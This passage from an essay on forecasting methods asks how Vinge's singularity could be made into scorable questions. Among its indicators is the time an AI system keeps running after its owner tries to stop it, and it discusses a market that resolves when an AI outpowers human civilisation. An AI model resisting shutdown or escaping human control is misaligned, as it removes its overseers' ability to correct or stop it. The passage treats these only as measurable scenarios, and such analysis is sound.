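Accuracy could also fall because the questions get harder. A forecaster who knows only how often a type of event happens will score 0.09 on average if it happens 10% of the time, and 0.25 if it happens half the time. If a platform replaced the first kind of question with the second, its average score could nearly triple even though its forecasters were just as good. AI questions may already be hard in this sense, which would help explain Metaculus's modest record on them. Accuracy might also fall because good forecasters leave for better-paid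 work or careless judges resolve questions wrongly.

One way to correct for difficulty is to compare the panel with a simple rule that predicts from past frequencies, but this can hide a real horizon. An upheaval would make past frequencies misleading, so a panel that adapted slightly faster than the rule could beat it by more than before even if both did badly. The judge should therefore also look at the panel's raw score, and keep the types of question fixed.

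With a fixed list, the panel could keep scoring well even if it could no longer predict anything important. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the *Comments*, thought forecasts of population, weather and oil prices might remain fairly accurate but no longer reflect the progress of civilisation.

The rules also have to specify who is forecasting. Chislenko thought change would outrun people without technological help, while research groups might come to predict the system better than anyone had before. If people could ask a reliable machine what would happen next year, it would be odd to say that the future had become unpredictable. But Vinge's claim was about human understanding, so a test of it should use people working without AI. The question could be:

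*Will a panel working without AI have an average Brier score of 0.24 or more in three consecutive years from 2029 to 2044? Each January, 50 people who have passed the same entry test give probabilities for 100 events in the coming year. An independent organiser draws the events at random from 1,000 question templates published before 2027 ends. The question is void if the panel's average score for 2027 and 2028 is above 0.18, or if the organiser misses a year for lack of money.*

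The trial years show that the panel could initially forecast these events. A yes answer would show that people could no longer predict a broad range of events one year ahead, but not that superhuman intelligence was the cause.

### Choosing an indicator of social disruption

Social disruption needs its own questions, separate from those about predictability, because a society can be disrupted in ways that everyone foresaw, or become harder to predict while daily life goes on as usual. The first contributor to the *Comments* expected most of humanity to take no part in the singularity and hardly notice it.

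Vinge wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". To test a prediction like this, a forecaster needs an indicator, a threshold and a baseline (the indicator's normal value and usual variation). Without a threshold, people can date the event to almost any time. Vinge recalled, for example, someone at a 1982 conference who thought the gentlest version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

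Vinge's 1993 essay suggests two indicators. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until there was true technological unemployment, and he expected ideas to spread ever faster. The table adds a direct test of control.

| Indicator | Baseline | Possible threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs | About 80% | 20 points lower for a full year | War or political collapse while people keep their jobs |
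| Time an AI system keeps running after its owner tries to stop it | No complete public record | 30 days | Systems that people could stop but don't |
| Time for a new idea to become commonplace | About 18 months, by Vinge's guess in 1993 | One month | Ideas that spread quickly and change little |

The jobs indicator is the easiest to use, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure every month. It fell to about 70% in April 2020 as the pandemic closed businesses and then recovered, so the threshold should require the fall to last a full year. A forecaster should also measure the fall from today's level, because a low level isn't itself a sign of collapse. Around 1950 only about 65% of this age group had paid jobs, because most married women did unpaid work at home. A fall in employment would not necessarily be a disaster, since many people might choose to stop working if machines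 made everyone rich.

Wars and pandemics can make a threshold much less informative. Suppose they push an indicator past its threshold once every fifty years on average. The chance of this happening at least once in the eighteen years from 2027 to 2044 is about 30%, even if AI has no effect. A forecaster who gave 35% would be saying very little about the singularity. The threshold should be far beyond the effects of ordinary disasters, or a panel should decide separately whether AI was the cause.

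The stopping test comes closest to measuring "beyond human control", but it measures only whether people are able to stop the technology, not whether they are willing to. Vinge argued that governments could be in "deadly fear" of the technology and still pursue it, because each would expect a rival to build it first. If every off switch worked but nobody used one, the test would show perfect control, although many people would say that humanity had lost it.

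The spread of ideas is the weakest of the three. Vinge based his figure on his own experience as a writer and admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. A judge would have to decide when an idea had become commonplace, which is nearly as vague as deciding when the singularity had happened.

### A question whose judge may not survive

The Manifold market *How many years until the singularity?* (2022) concerns disruption in its most extreme form. It resolves when "a recursively self-improving AI outpowers the combined might of human civilization". An undated copy of the market shows an expected wait of 23 years from December 2022, which gives 2045, the year Kurzweil forecast.

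The word "outpowers" could refer to military force, wealth, computing or the ability to persuade. An AI system might be able to win a war against all of humanity but never fight one, in which case nobody would observe the event. The market also doesn't specify whether human-controlled AI systems count toward humanity's side. If a government uses one AI to resist another, its AI is presumably part of humanity's combined might, so humanity's strength grows along with the technology.

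One commenter asked about a powerful AI that stays under its operators' control, "a superhuman pet". The reply was that the market requires "a runaway singularity", which excludes such an AI but adds another undefined term. The same commenter thought that a benevolent AI free of human control should count. That seems to fit the rule, but if such an AI counts, the result would give little information about whether people were harmed.

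The market's creator decides the outcome alone and promises to "do my darnedest to resolve this market when the singularity arrives". If an AI system has overpowered human civilisation, the creator may be dead, the site may be gone, or the AI may control both. A panel of judges or a second data source would help if one organisation closed, but not if they all did.

This also distorts the forecasts made beforehand. Suppose a trader thinks the event has a 40% chance of happening before 2045, but that winnings will be paid and worth having in only half of the cases where it happens. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens will then pay off 20% of the time, and its opposite will pay off 60% of the time. The trader should buy the contract only if it costs less than

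0.20/(0.20 + 0.60) = $0.25

An observer would read this price as a 25% chance, although the trader believes the chance is 40%. If the winnings were always worthless after the event, the price should be zero however likely the event was. Brier scores have the same problem, because a forecaster who cares only about the scores that someone eventually calculates does best by reporting 25%. Manifold's traders use play money, so some may report their honest beliefs anyway, but a prize decades away gives them little reason to think hard.

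If the Singularity makes money useless, a believer gains nothing by collecting on a bet after it happens. Paying the believer in advance partly avoids this problem. The sceptic gives the believer $100 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in 2045 if the event hasn't happened. Ignoring interest, a believer who gives the event a 40% chance breaks even by agreeing to repay about $167, since there is a 60% chance of having to pay. The believer can spend the $100 while money is still useful, and the sceptic is owed money only if the event hasn't made it useless. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to pay, and the two still have to agree on a definition of the event.

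A platform could instead ask about earlier and milder events, such as the first AI system to run for 30 days after its owner tries to stop it. Courts, newspapers and forecasting sites would probably survive such an event. Forecasts of the final catastrophe would still go unscored, but forecasters could build a record on the steps that might lead to it.

Forecasters can predict the prediction horizon if they define it as a measured decline in how well people foresee events, though nobody could confirm the decline until several years after it began. Vinge's stronger claim, that the old models become useless, is so broad that no finite list of questions could establish it. A forecast of social disruption is easier to score, but only if it names an indicator, such as jobs. The more completely a singularity overturned society, the less likely anyone would be left to score the forecast.
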